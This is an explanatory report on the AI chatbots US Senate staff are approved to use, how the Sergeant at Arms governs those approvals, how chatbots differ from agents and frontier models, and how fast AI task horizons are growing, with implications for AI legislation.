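# What AI tools US Senate offices may use, and what that means for regulating AI

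## Who chooses the Senate's AI tools, and how does a chatbot differ from an agent?

The 100 members of the United States Senate, the upper chamber of Congress, vote on federal law, including proposed laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and they and their staff also use AI in their work. Since March 2026, Senate staff have been allowed to use three AI chatbots for official business: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Much of the debate over AI safety concerns other systems. Some are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and which Senate staff have no general authorisation to use. Others are models more capable than any their developers offer to the public.

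### How a Senate office works

Most people who work for the Senate work for a single senator. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 6,019 staff in the chamber's 2022 telephone directory. Of these, 4,162 worked in senators' own offices, known as personal offices, and 1,194 for committees. Nearly all the rest worked for party leaders or the Senate's administrative officers. These counts are approximate because a directory can omit people or list them twice, but there appears to be no official public count. On these figures, the average personal office has about 42 people, roughly 25 in Washington and 17 in the senator's home state.

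Each Senate office is an independent employer that sets its own job requirements and pay, according to the Senate Employment Office's *Job Responsibilities and Skills* (2023). Titles and duties therefore vary, but the Employment Office describes a common pattern. Legislative correspondents research and draft replies to constituents. Legislative assistants each follow a set of policy subjects, draft bills and amendments, recommend how the senator should vote, and write the senator's memos and briefings for hearings. A legislative director reviews all of this work.

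Senate offices have few legislative assistants for the many subjects they cover. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan agency that does research for Congress, analysed job advertisements from both chambers for *Congressional Staff* (2025). In the 144 advertisements for legislative assistants, portfolios ranged from one to nine issues, and offices typically asked for no more than two years of relevant experience in Congress. Senate legislative directors managed 12 to 18 people. An assistant who handles AI may well handle several unrelated subjects too.

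More specialised staff work for committees. The Senate has 24 committees, including four it shares with the House of Representatives. Their professional staff find witnesses, plan hearings, draft questions and write bills within the committee's jurisdiction. Policy staff usually answer to the chair or to the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Even committee staffs are modest in size. The Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation had 71 listed staff in 2022, for a jurisdiction far wider than AI.

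No senator can master every subject that comes to a vote, so what a senator knows about a technical subject depends largely on staff. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who went to work in the Senate, interviewed 30 senior congressional aides for *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Kirshenbaum describes senior staff as the "primary filters" for the information that reaches elected officials. An office may designate one or two legislative assistants as its "science people", often without any formal scientific training. Kirshenbaum had scientific training, but the job covered subjects outside fisheries biology, from clean energy to Superfund sites, which are polluted places on a federal clean-up list.

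A survey of senior aides gives some support to the same conclusion. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reported that 84% of respondents thought adequate staff knowledge and skills were "very important" to the working of Congress, while 54% were satisfied with current staff knowledge and skills. It also found that 81% felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. The evidence is limited because only 138 people answered, 5% of those invited, and fewer than a third of them worked for the Senate.

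Aides sometimes get almost no direction on AI. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the news site Transformer that congressional staff come to him with a common problem. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes his paraphrase of it: "my boss wants to do something on AI". With no further direction, these aides have to work out what the "something" should be, so their own familiarity with AI might affect the law as well as their productivity.

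### Who decides what software staff may use

The Sergeant at Arms (SAA) is the Senate officer whose staff run the chamber's security and computing. The post began as doorkeeper in the First Congress and has since taken on duties in law enforcement, ceremony and administration. The Senate elects the SAA, typically by unanimous consent (CRS, *Senate Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper*, 2025). Jennifer Hemingway has held the post since January 2025. The SAA's Office of the Chief Information Officer runs the Senate's networks, information security, help desks and office equipment, so the SAA both supplies the Senate's software and is responsible for its cybersecurity.

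That office also approves AI tools. In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026), given to an appropriations subcommittee in April, Hemingway said that the SAA had issued an AI policy for the Senate in October 2025. The SAA had also set up an AI Governance Board to provide oversight and manage risk, and had approved the three chatbots with the board's support.

CRS's *Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper of the Senate* (2011) explains that the Committee on Rules and Administration oversees the SAA's operations because it has jurisdiction over the Senate's internal affairs. The SAA also needs the committee's approval to pay for programming services in advance, under the U.S. Code's *Advance payments for computer programing services* (2020), and the neighbouring section sets the same condition for multi-year software contracts. The Committee on Appropriations handles funding, and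 Hemingway asked it for an extra $2.8 million to pay for AI licences beyond fiscal year 2026. Approving a particular chatbot does not require a vote of the full Senate.

Each office can then set its own rules. The chief information officer announced the three approvals in a memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The memo makes staff subject to both the Senate AI policy and any policy of their own office, so aides with the same job in different offices may be allowed to use different tools. Personal offices also employ systems administrators, who recommend software and make sure colleagues follow the Senate's cybersecurity requirements.

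The approvals cover use "with Senate data", a broad term. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms* defines Senate data as any email, other electronic communication, metadata or other information of a Senate office, and "Senate office" includes employees and interns. The AI policy need not follow this wording exactly, because Congress wrote it for a section on electronic services. Under that definition, though, a draft speech or a constituent's letter would count, so an aide could hardly use a chatbot for ordinary work without giving it Senate data.

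### Models, products and permissions

It helps to separate an AI tool's model, product and permissions, because a decision about one doesn't settle the others. People often speak of "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" as if each were one thing.

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as a paragraph of text. Chatbots rely on large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. A product is what a company builds around a model, including the window where the user types, the storage for past conversations, the connections to other software and the controls for administrators. Permissions limit what a product can access and do in a given workplace, such as which files it can open or whether it can send an email without a person's approval.

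Events in the House show why the first distinction matters. In June 2023 the House barred its staff from using the free version of ChatGPT. In 2024 it also barred Microsoft's Copilot, which GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school* described as built on the same large language model. Officials said they feared that Copilot would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved, an objection unrelated to the model. Microsoft's remedy was a different product, a more secure version for governments that it said it was preparing.

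Even an approved tool can have narrow permissions. According to the Senate memo, Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless a user includes it in a prompt, the message typed to the chatbot. It does not search shared folders, email or internal drives on its own, so an aide who wants a summary of ten documents has to find and supply them. This limit comes from how Microsoft and the Senate have set up the product, so a more capable model would not remove it.

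Consumer and enterprise licences may provide the same model on different terms. With a consumer licence, an individual opens an account and accepts the company's standard terms. With an enterprise licence, an organisation buys accounts for its staff under a contract that typically covers security and data handling, and its administrators control who has an account and which features work. The SAA approved Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise for staff to whom the Senate has assigned a licence, so the approval doesn't cover an aide's personal subscription to either service.

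A personal subscription can still do a lot. Zack Florman, a House member's communications director with no coding background, used his personal Gemini subscription on his own time to build a website that monitors official House pages for changes to the floor schedule, alerts staff to each update and summarizes bills. Aubrey Wilson, managing director of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that teaches legislatures about technology, described his project in the foundation's newsletter in spring 2026.

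### Chatbots, agents and frontier models

A chatbot answers a user's messages and works mainly with what the user gives it. An agent carries out a multi-step task using tools such as files, a browser or code. The two can share a model, and TechTarget's *AI agent vs. chatbot* lists large language models among the technologies common to both. They differ in the software around the model and in what that software is allowed to do.

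An agent typically works in a loop. The user states a goal, and the software sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for example to open a document. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next request. This repeats until the task is finished or a person intervenes.

An aide who needs to know how an amendment would change a bill can paste both texts into a chatbot, read the comparison and decide what to do next. If the aide instead uses an agent that can browse the web and open the office's files, the aide might only have to name the amendment. The agent could then find the texts, compare them, look up the senator's earlier statements, write a memo and save it in the right folder.

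Official definitions stress this independence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes agents in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) as systems that can create content and also "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks". CRS's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* gives members of Congress a definition from IBM, in which the system pursues a specific goal "with limited supervision".

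Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found in *Lost in Definition* that some firms emphasise the autonomous use of tools while others emphasise an interface in ordinary language. Some definitions would include simple rule-based automation. Wilson counts Copilot inside Word or Outlook as an "embedded" agent, which helps with a single task while the user sits at the keyboard, and distinguishes it from "autonomous" agents, which can run a whole workflow alone. According to the Senate memo, staff may see Copilot as a sidebar in Word and Excel. The Senate may therefore already have agents under the broad definition, but under the narrower one, which fits most of the safety debate better, it has approved chatbots.

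The SAA evidently treats the approval of agents as a separate decision. Hemingway told the subcommittee that in fiscal year 2027 the SAA would review "agentic" capabilities that can perform tasks for users across existing platforms, such as booking plane tickets. Wilson wrote in the spring that no parliamentary institution, including the House and Senate, had formally approved agents for internal use.

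The Department of Defense had gone further with technology from one of the Senate's own suppliers. Its personnel used a version of Gemini's Agent Designer to build more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents in about five weeks, according to Wilson. They built the agents by describing what they wanted in plain language, and could use them only for unclassified work. The Senate's Gemini Chat belongs to the same family of products, though the versions of the model may differ. The phrase "the Senate has ChatGPT" also leaves out which model staff can select, whether the product can reach an office's files, and whether administrators have turned on features that let it act.

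A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose the description within months without changing. The term refers to a model's rank, and both chatbots and agents can run on either frontier or older models. Some frontier models are not available to the public. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to an invitation-only programme of more than forty organisations, because the model can find and exploit flaws in software. As far as Wilson knew, the executive branch took part in the programme and Congress did not.

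Senate aides who help write AI law can therefore use well-known AI products at work without having used the kinds of systems the law is meant to govern. Does this make senators less able to regulate those systems well? If so, would giving staff wider access solve the problem, or does Congress need other ways to learn what AI can do?

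## What may Senate staff use, and what do they use in practice?

The Sergeant at Arms has let staff use chatbots more widely in stages since 2023. At each stage, the main question was what information staff could enter. Much less is public about what the software itself is allowed to do, such as open an office's files or carry out a task on its own, even though these abilities distinguish agents from chatbots.

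### From the 2023 notice to the two-tier policy

The Senate Sergeant at Arms' chief information officer issued the first guidance on chatbots in December 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023). The notice to staff, *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation*, covered OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI Chat. The office rated the risk of each service as moderate, provided that staff followed required controls. Staff could use the services only for research and evaluation, and only with non-sensitive data. The officer advised them to treat AI tools much as they would search engines and other public websites.

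Under those terms an aide could ask ChatGPT how export licences work. Pasting in an unannounced bill would probably have broken the condition on data, and sending a constituent a letter the chatbot had written would have gone beyond research.

Reporters found in 2024 that some congressional offices were experimenting with generative AI but that adoption was not widespread, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Some offices also had much more developed AI policies than others.

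The SAA replaced this arrangement with a more general one in October 2025, when it issued the Senate's AI policy. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI rules in both chambers, told FedScoop that the policy has two levels of approval. Staff may use Tier 1 tools with non-sensitive Senate data and Tier 2 tools with official Senate data. On this account, a tool's tier depends on the data it may receive and not on whether it can act without supervision. The policy may address unsupervised action elsewhere, but the Senate has not published the policy.

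The Senate doesn't publish a list of approved tools or the criteria for approving them either. The POPVOX Foundation bases its online tracker on its own reading of internal House and Senate documents. Wilson complained to FedScoop that this secrecy makes it hard to hold the two chambers accountable or to compare them with executive agencies, which publish much about how they govern AI. As a result, outsiders also know the Senate's rules mostly from leaks and second-hand descriptions, including the memo that announced the first Tier 2 approvals.

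### What the March 2026 memo permits

The chief information officer sent that one-page memo on 9 March 2026. It approved Copilot Chat, Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise for use with Senate data. All Senate employees could use Copilot Chat immediately, on the web or on a phone, because it was already part of the Senate's Microsoft 365 system. The SAA would also give each employee one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, with details to follow within thirty days. An aide can therefore use Copilot and one of the other two chatbots at no cost to the office, but cannot compare all three with the free licences alone.

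Most of the memo concerns Copilot. In the text that 404 Media published, the chief information officer suggested using it for routine work such as editing documents, preparing talking points and doing research.

Staff lack general permission to use agents because the SAA approves tools individually and, as far as Wilson knew in the spring, had not formally approved an agent. The memo itself does not ban agents or use the word "agent". It states that Copilot does not search files or email on its own, but this appears in a passage about Copilot Chat and describes how that product works in the Senate's systems. The memo contains no similar statement about Gemini or ChatGPT. The SAA could therefore approve an agent without reversing anything in the memo.

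The memo's security assurances also apply only to Copilot. The officer wrote that Copilot runs in Microsoft's government cloud and that the Senate's usual controls protect whatever staff share with it. Gemini and ChatGPT may well have equivalent protection, since the SAA approved them for the same data, but the memo does not describe it.

The memo's published text contains no warning against entering classified or sensitive material, although *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reported that the memo included one. The Senate's separate AI policy does advise staff not to enter personally identifiable information or information about physical security, according to the POPVOX Foundation's review. A New York Times article, which also appeared in The Spokesman-Review as *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, cited the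 review.

That advice limits the approval more than the phrase "with Senate data" suggests. A constituent's letter about a delayed veterans' benefit is Senate data under the definition in federal law, but it contains a name, an address and probably medical details. An aide who follows the policy would have to remove these before asking a chatbot to summarise the letter. The advice may predate the Tier 2 approvals, and the SAA may have since relaxed it.

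Committee aides with security clearances already work under strict protocols, but it was unclear in March whether the SAA had given committees specific guidance on chatbots. The Spokesman-Review reported that a spokesperson for the Intelligence Committee's Democrats declined to comment, citing security, and that the Republicans' spokesperson and the SAA did not immediately respond.

The largest gap in the available information concerns the features that administrators can switch on or off under an enterprise licence. The SAA has not said publicly whether the Senate's licences include agents, tools for writing and running code, extended research functions or connections to an office's files.

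FedScoop asked the SAA how it approves tools and how it was buying these three, but got no answer. OpenAI and Google did not answer questions about their agreements with the Senate, and Microsoft declined to comment.

### What the SAA has reviewed since

Hemingway gave the fullest public account of the SAA's plans in testimony on 22 April 2026, when the SAA had more than 40 reviews of additional AI tools in progress. At the hearing, Hemingway said "approximately 40 AI tools" were under risk assessment and hoped that the approved list would grow, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*. Hemingway's written testimony does not name the tools or give a date for any decision. The tools could include powerful agents, or they could mostly be transcription services and other office software.

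Hemingway also told senators that the SAA would evaluate models that offices could use without connecting to the cloud, and asked for money to hire a data scientist to lead development of a large language model on the Senate's own premises. Such a system might let staff use AI on documents that they could not send to an outside company. In fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the SAA planned to review AI agents and the AI features that suppliers have added to software the Senate already uses. Those reviews may now be under way.

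Hemingway's budget request included an extra $2.8 million for licences, or about $465 for each person in the Senate's 2022 telephone directory. AI companies have offered executive agencies a year's access for $1 or less, but FedScoop could not establish whether Congress had received similar terms. The size of the request suggests that the SAA expects to pay much more than a token price later, and to buy licences for most staff.

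The list of approved chatbots had not visibly changed by the summer. Wilson named the same three products in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), an interview published in June. A Washington Post investigation in August also named them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The Post's reporters had obtained internal policies from both chambers and found that more tools were under review. The SAA does not publish its decisions, so it could have approved or refused a tool after August without the public knowing.

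### Why is Claude missing from the list?

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is the most noticeable omission from the Senate's list, because House staff may use it. Some observers linked this to a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration that was at its height when the memo came out.

Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which can keep a company's technology out of federal systems. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and several other agencies, calling the designation "unprecedented and unlawful", as RedState reported two days after the memo. President Trump had also ordered the government to stop using Claude, and the State Department switched to ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer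 available’*.

The chief information officer gave no reason for leaving Claude out, and the memo mentions neither Anthropic nor the dispute. The timing makes a connection to the dispute plausible, and a security office might reasonably hesitate to approve a supplier that the government had just called a risk.

The SAA may simply have started with suppliers it already knew. The three companies whose products it approved in 2026 are the same three whose products it allowed in 2023, long before the dispute (Bard and Bing Chat had since become Gemini and Copilot). The Senate also belongs to a different branch of government from the agencies that Trump was directing, and the House still permitted Claude in August, so the dispute did not force Congress as a whole to drop it. Claude could also be one of the 40 or so tools under assessment. On the public evidence, the dispute might have influenced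 the decision but does not seem necessary to explain it.

Whatever the reason, a Senate aide who works on AI legislation cannot use Claude, one of the leading developers' main products, for official work. The aide can still read about it, watch a demonstration or pay to use it at home.

### How offices apply the rules

Senate offices may not go beyond the SAA's list, but each can set stricter rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, recently worked out an AI policy with her staff. Under the policy, staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to generate final products such as floor speeches or public remarks. They may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. Everyone has to take AI training, and the office carries out unannounced spot checks.

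Slotkin said she did not want to forbid the newest tools but also did not want "absolute schlock showing up in my memos". She assumed that young staff would find new ways to use AI whatever she did. Her policy is unusual because it includes a way to check whether staff follow it. Like the Senate's tiers, the public parts of her policy cover what goes into a chatbot and what staff do with the result, but not how much a tool may do unsupervised.

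Wilson told Tews that some members with a background in technology have staff who have fully adopted AI, while others have banned it completely. Some senators use chatbots themselves, according to the Post's investigation. Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across his state. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, uses it to look up demographic information. Both uses are closer to using a search engine than to delegating a task.

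The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides from both chambers, and most said they did not know the rules on AI. Nobody the reporters asked could name a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined someone for breaking its AI rules. A spokesperson for the SAA did not respond to questions about enforcement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, detecting violations mostly depends on staff reporting a colleague or themselves. The interviews are not a representative survey, and some of the most striking accounts came from the House, but Senate staff are probably not much better informed, because the Senate's policy leaves so much to individual offices.

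A Republican press secretary, whose chamber the article does not identify, had found her press assistant breaking their office's policy by using AI. She also thought it unfair that offices with looser rules could produce more opinion articles. Such competition could push offices to use AI more, even where a senator has doubts about it.

Some of this activity happens in personal accounts, outside the approved tools. Another Republican aide, whose chamber is also unidentified, exported his contacts and years of text messages into a personal Claude account. He had Claude build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including which pitches they accepted and which exchanges went badly. The database updates itself with each new conversation. He also uses Claude to manage his office's communications budget, the public money the office spends on mail and advertisements to constituents. He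 told the Post he knew he was not supposed to enter constituent data but was unsure about the rest of the rules.

In the Senate, that arrangement would fall outside the March approval because Claude is not on the list and a personal account is not a Senate licence. It also goes well beyond asking a chatbot for a summary, so some aides may have more experience of advanced AI than their official tools allow. The number of Senate staff who do this is unknown. Roll Call described Zack Florman's website for tracking the House floor. He is a clearer case of someone learning from a personal subscription, but he works for the House.

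By contrast, Wilson told Tews that many staffers had never tried ChatGPT. Some worry that chatbots will invent facts, and others have never had a free hour to try one. The approved list is hardly the obstacle for these staffers, so adding an agent to it would probably change little by itself.

Wilson partly blames a lack of training. The chambers' technology offices approve tools but are reluctant to tell staff how to use them, because they want each member to decide how far to go. The POPVOX Foundation sends trainers to individual offices, where people are more willing to ask basic questions than in a large briefing. The trainers begin with the chamber's rules and the office's own policy, then demonstrate the approved models. If the office has no policy, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one.

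Hemingway gave senators a somewhat more positive account, saying that the SAA had restarted an AI working group, open to all Senate staff, in which more than 300 people from 78 offices share successes and problems. The Senate's training office also offers AI instruction and a self-paced online course. Both accounts can be true, because 300 people are about 5% of the staff in the 2022 directory, and joining a group that meets online does not require much practice with the tools. Wilson's foundation provides training and campaigns for a new congressional office devoted to AI, so it has some interest in stressing the need. Her description of staff who have never written a prompt is still useful, because she met them in offices that were interested enough to invite her.

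### What spending records can and cannot show

POPVOX compiles public accounts of congressional spending into searchable data. For *Early signs of AI tool adoption in House of Representatives spending*, it looked in those accounts for the names of AI companies and products.

The search found $156,693 of House spending on identifiable AI tools between January 2025 and March 2026. Nearly half of this, $70,985, came in the last three months, about 3.5 times as much as in the same months a year earlier. OpenAI accounted for 72% of the total. The same search found no spending on OpenAI, Anthropic, Copilot, xAI's Grok or several other AI products in the Senate's records from October 2024 to March 2026.

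The House publishes its spending as structured data, while the Senate publishes PDF reports, from which POPVOX could extract only aggregate and sample data. POPVOX warned that its result "does not prove the Senate is not using AI tools".

Even a perfect search of spending records would miss much of the Senate's AI use because of how the tools are paid for. Copilot Chat comes with the Senate's existing Microsoft contract, so offices that use it have no separate bill to report. The SAA pays for the Gemini and ChatGPT licences, and a personal Claude account that an aide pays for does not appear in official spending. Similarly, the House bought about 6,000 Copilot licences, but the name "Copilot" appears in none of its spending entries.

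The Senate records in the search also end too early, on 31 March 2026. That is about three weeks after the memo, and the chief information officer had until early April to explain how staff could get their free licences. Later reports might show what the SAA paid in total, but they would not show how many people use the licences, how often, or for what. The number of licences claimed and the number of monthly active users would be much more informative, but Hemingway's written testimony includes neither.

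## What can frontier systems do that the approved chatbots cannot?

The Senate's chatbots can differ from the strongest AI products on sale in which model they offer, how long they can work on one task, which tools and files they can use, and whether they can act without a new prompt at each step. The difference in models looks fairly small. The other three differences are larger, and they matter more as models become able to complete longer tasks.

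### Which models can staff use?

AI companies sell separate government versions of some products, with extra security controls, and these versions often get new features later. The Senate's version of Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's government clouds. At the start of April 2026, Copilot Chat in those clouds used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to a post on Microsoft's public sector blog, *Continuing our momentum* (elisabeth_jones, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, as Wilson noted in the POPVOX Foundation's newsletter. Microsoft may have updated Copilot since, but an aide using it that spring probably had an older model than the best one OpenAI sold to the public.

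Which version of ChatGPT the Senate has is less clear. OpenAI sells one that has passed FedRAMP Moderate, a security review mainly for executive agencies, but the Senate memo approved "ChatGPT Enterprise" without specifying a version. OpenAI's announcement that agencies could use its products at this security level listed GPT-5.5 among the available models, so it came at least six weeks after the memo. The Senate may therefore have started with the commercial version, and may have switched since.

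If staff do have the government version, the model probably doesn't limit them much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists every flagship GPT model as available to government customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's, but warns that models and features may reach government customers at different times than other customers.

Individual subscribers sometimes get a new model before any large organisation does. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for 29 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol went first to Pro subscribers and later to enterprise customers, whose administrators had to enable it. The model was available in two parts of ChatGPT, Work and Codex. Work is an agent that can create documents, use connected apps and operate a browser, and Codex is an agent for writing and running code. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in Work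 and Codex but not in Chat, the ordinary question-and-answer mode. An organisation that allows only Chat can therefore miss some models as well as the agents.

### What can the software do with the model?

The table compares Copilot Chat, as the Senate memo describes it, with the government and commercial versions of ChatGPT in autumn 2026.

| | Copilot Chat in the Senate | Government ChatGPT, on the web | Government ChatGPT, desktop app | Commercial ChatGPT Enterprise |
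|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of work | One answer per prompt | One answer per prompt | Tasks of many steps, in Work and Codex | Tasks of many steps, which can continue while the user's computer is asleep |
| Tools and files | Whatever the user puts in the prompt | Whatever the user supplies, plus stored copies of web pages | Code, plug-ins and stored copies of web pages | Code, a browser, and apps such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook |
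| Action without a new prompt | None | None | Automations | Tasks that run on a schedule or after a set event |

The commercial features include scheduled team tasks as well as conversation. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT posts a weekly project update to a company's Slack channel, covering progress, obstacles and next steps. A Senate office could use the same feature to compile each week's committee notices and circulate a summary every Friday, if the SAA allowed it.

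OpenAI says a standard ChatGPT Enterprise seat includes an agent, Codex and a research tool called Deep Research, but administrators can restrict much of this. The SAA had apparently not approved any agent by the spring, so it has presumably switched such features off or bought a version without them. It also has to keep checking what the product includes, which has changed since March. OpenAI added an assistant for Microsoft Word in September and announced that access would be on by default from 1 October, although an organisation's Microsoft administrators also have to allow it.

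Much of the difference for Copilot comes from the licence. With a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, Copilot Chat can use an organisation's files, emails and meetings. The Senate's free version matches Copilot Chat without that licence.

Government versions lag behind commercial ones, but by less than they used to. In 2025 Microsoft's comparison listed agents as unavailable in its main government cloud. By April 2026 government customers there could build their own agents, and were starting to get one called Researcher, which gathers information from an organisation's documents over several steps and drafts a report. An earlier 2026 edition of OpenAI's feature list for its government version had Work mode as "coming soon" and the desktop app in limited rollout. The current list includes both, although the web version still has only Chat. Government customers can now buy agents, so the lag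 no longer explains why Senate staff lack them. The SAA's approvals and choice of licences probably matter more.

Some of the lag remains. When Microsoft released Copilot for its government cloud in 2025, it turned web search off by default, which it said was to keep sensitive information inside the protected environment. The government version of ChatGPT searches stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. This is a drawback for legislative staff, because a bill can change overnight.

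Copilot Chat has also gained abilities that make it more like an agent. By April the government version could run code within a conversation to analyse data and could read text in an uploaded image. If administrators allow it, an aide could upload a spreadsheet of grants and get totals by state without knowing how to write the formula. The aide would still have to find the spreadsheet and start each analysis.

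### Checking a bill with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose a 300-page bill contains 60 provisions that amend existing law, and 40 trade groups and nonprofits have sent letters about it (these numbers are invented). A legislative assistant needs a table showing what each provision would change and which groups object to it.

With a chatbot, the assistant uploads the bill and asks for a list of the provisions that amend existing law. Many of these make no sense on their own. One might only replace "may" with "shall" in a numbered paragraph of another statute. The assistant looks up the current paragraph, pastes it into the chatbot, asks what the change would do, reads the answer and copies it into the table. After doing this 60 times, the assistant uploads the letters one by one and asks which provisions each discusses. That makes 100 exchanges, which at five minutes each would take a little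 over eight hours.

Errors can come from the person or the software. The chatbot may leave a provision off the first list or misread an amendment, and the assistant may paste an outdated version of the statute. The chatbot could also miss that a definition on page 12 changes the meaning of a provision on page 240 if the assistant asks about the two in separate conversations. But the assistant sees each answer beside the legal text it describes, so they have a fair chance of noticing a mistake.

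With an agent, the assistant puts the bill and the letters in a folder, gives the agent access to the folder and to an official website for the U.S. Code, and describes the table. The agent then works through the same steps without further prompts. It lists the provisions, opens each statute, writes out the law as amended, reads the letters and fills in the table. It could also write a short program to check that every passage containing the words "is amended" has a row. The assistant then has to decide how much of the finished table to trust.

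An agent's early mistakes can carry through the rest of its work. If it misses a provision at the start, it never opens the related statute or checks the letters for objections to that provision, and readers can't tell from the finished table that a row is missing. It might also open an outdated copy of the law and interpret it correctly, which produces a plausible but wrong answer.

Even a low error rate matters in a table this long. If the agent gets each of the 60 rows right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole table is correct is about 30% (0.98^60). On average, 1.2 rows would be wrong. If exactly one row is wrong and the assistant checks ten at random, the chance of finding it is one in six. Checking all 60 would use up part of the time saved. A chatbot might make just as many errors, but the assistant would already have read every answer.

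Both versions could use the same model. An aide with only the chatbot could learn how well the model reads a statute, but would learn little about how reliably it plans a long task or detects its own mistakes during one.

### A House aide's floor-tracking bot

Zack Florman, a congressional aide, used a personal Gemini subscription to build a tool for following the House floor. A legislative assistant in his office had asked if there was a way to track when the House clerk announces the next week's bills. Florman told Roll Call that he couldn't find a good tool, so he started making one during the December recess. When friends in other offices asked for access, he turned it into a website called The Capitol Wire.

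Besides sending alerts and summarising bills, the bot gives arguments for and against each bill and adds a section with page numbers so that readers can check its work. It also flags procedural moves that staff might overlook, such as a self-executing rule, which lets the House adopt a change to a bill without voting on that change separately.

A Senate aide could ask an approved chatbot to write a program like Florman's, but to get the same result, the aide would also need a place to run it, permission for it to visit websites day and night, and a way for it to send messages. Florman had all three because he was working on his own time and outside the House's systems. His subscription also gave him Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model was probably not the decisive advantage.

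Of the bot's two main jobs, detecting changes to web pages is easier to check than writing summaries, which can leave out the provision that matters most. Florman spends a few hours a week testing new features, and he thinks no office should replace a staffer with the tool, because AI is "not always accurate". His case shows that a motivated aide without programming skills can build something colleagues want, but not how many aides would do so if they had the chance.

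### How fast are these abilities growing?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, which the model may finish much faster.

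The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would have doubled just under 2.5 times in the almost nine months between the Senate's memo of 9 March and early December 2026, making it about 5.5 times as long. Over a two-year Congress, it would double 6.7 times. A committee that began work on an AI bill in the first month of a Congress could therefore be voting on it when the systems it covers can complete tasks roughly a hundred times as long as when it began.

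The published horizons have not grown quite that fast. Four days before the memo, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. Multiplying that by 5.5 gives 66 hours, far more than 27. The comparison is rough, because METR has since added harder tasks and the 95% confidence interval for the older estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months, or about a fiftyfold increase over a Congress. Either rate is very fast compared with legislation, but projecting either one forward assumes that the trend continues.

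ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

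A long horizon also doesn't mean an office can hand over every shorter task. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where errors are serious and hard to spot. Stating what a bill would do to existing law is probably such a task, and a 50% success rate would be useless for it.

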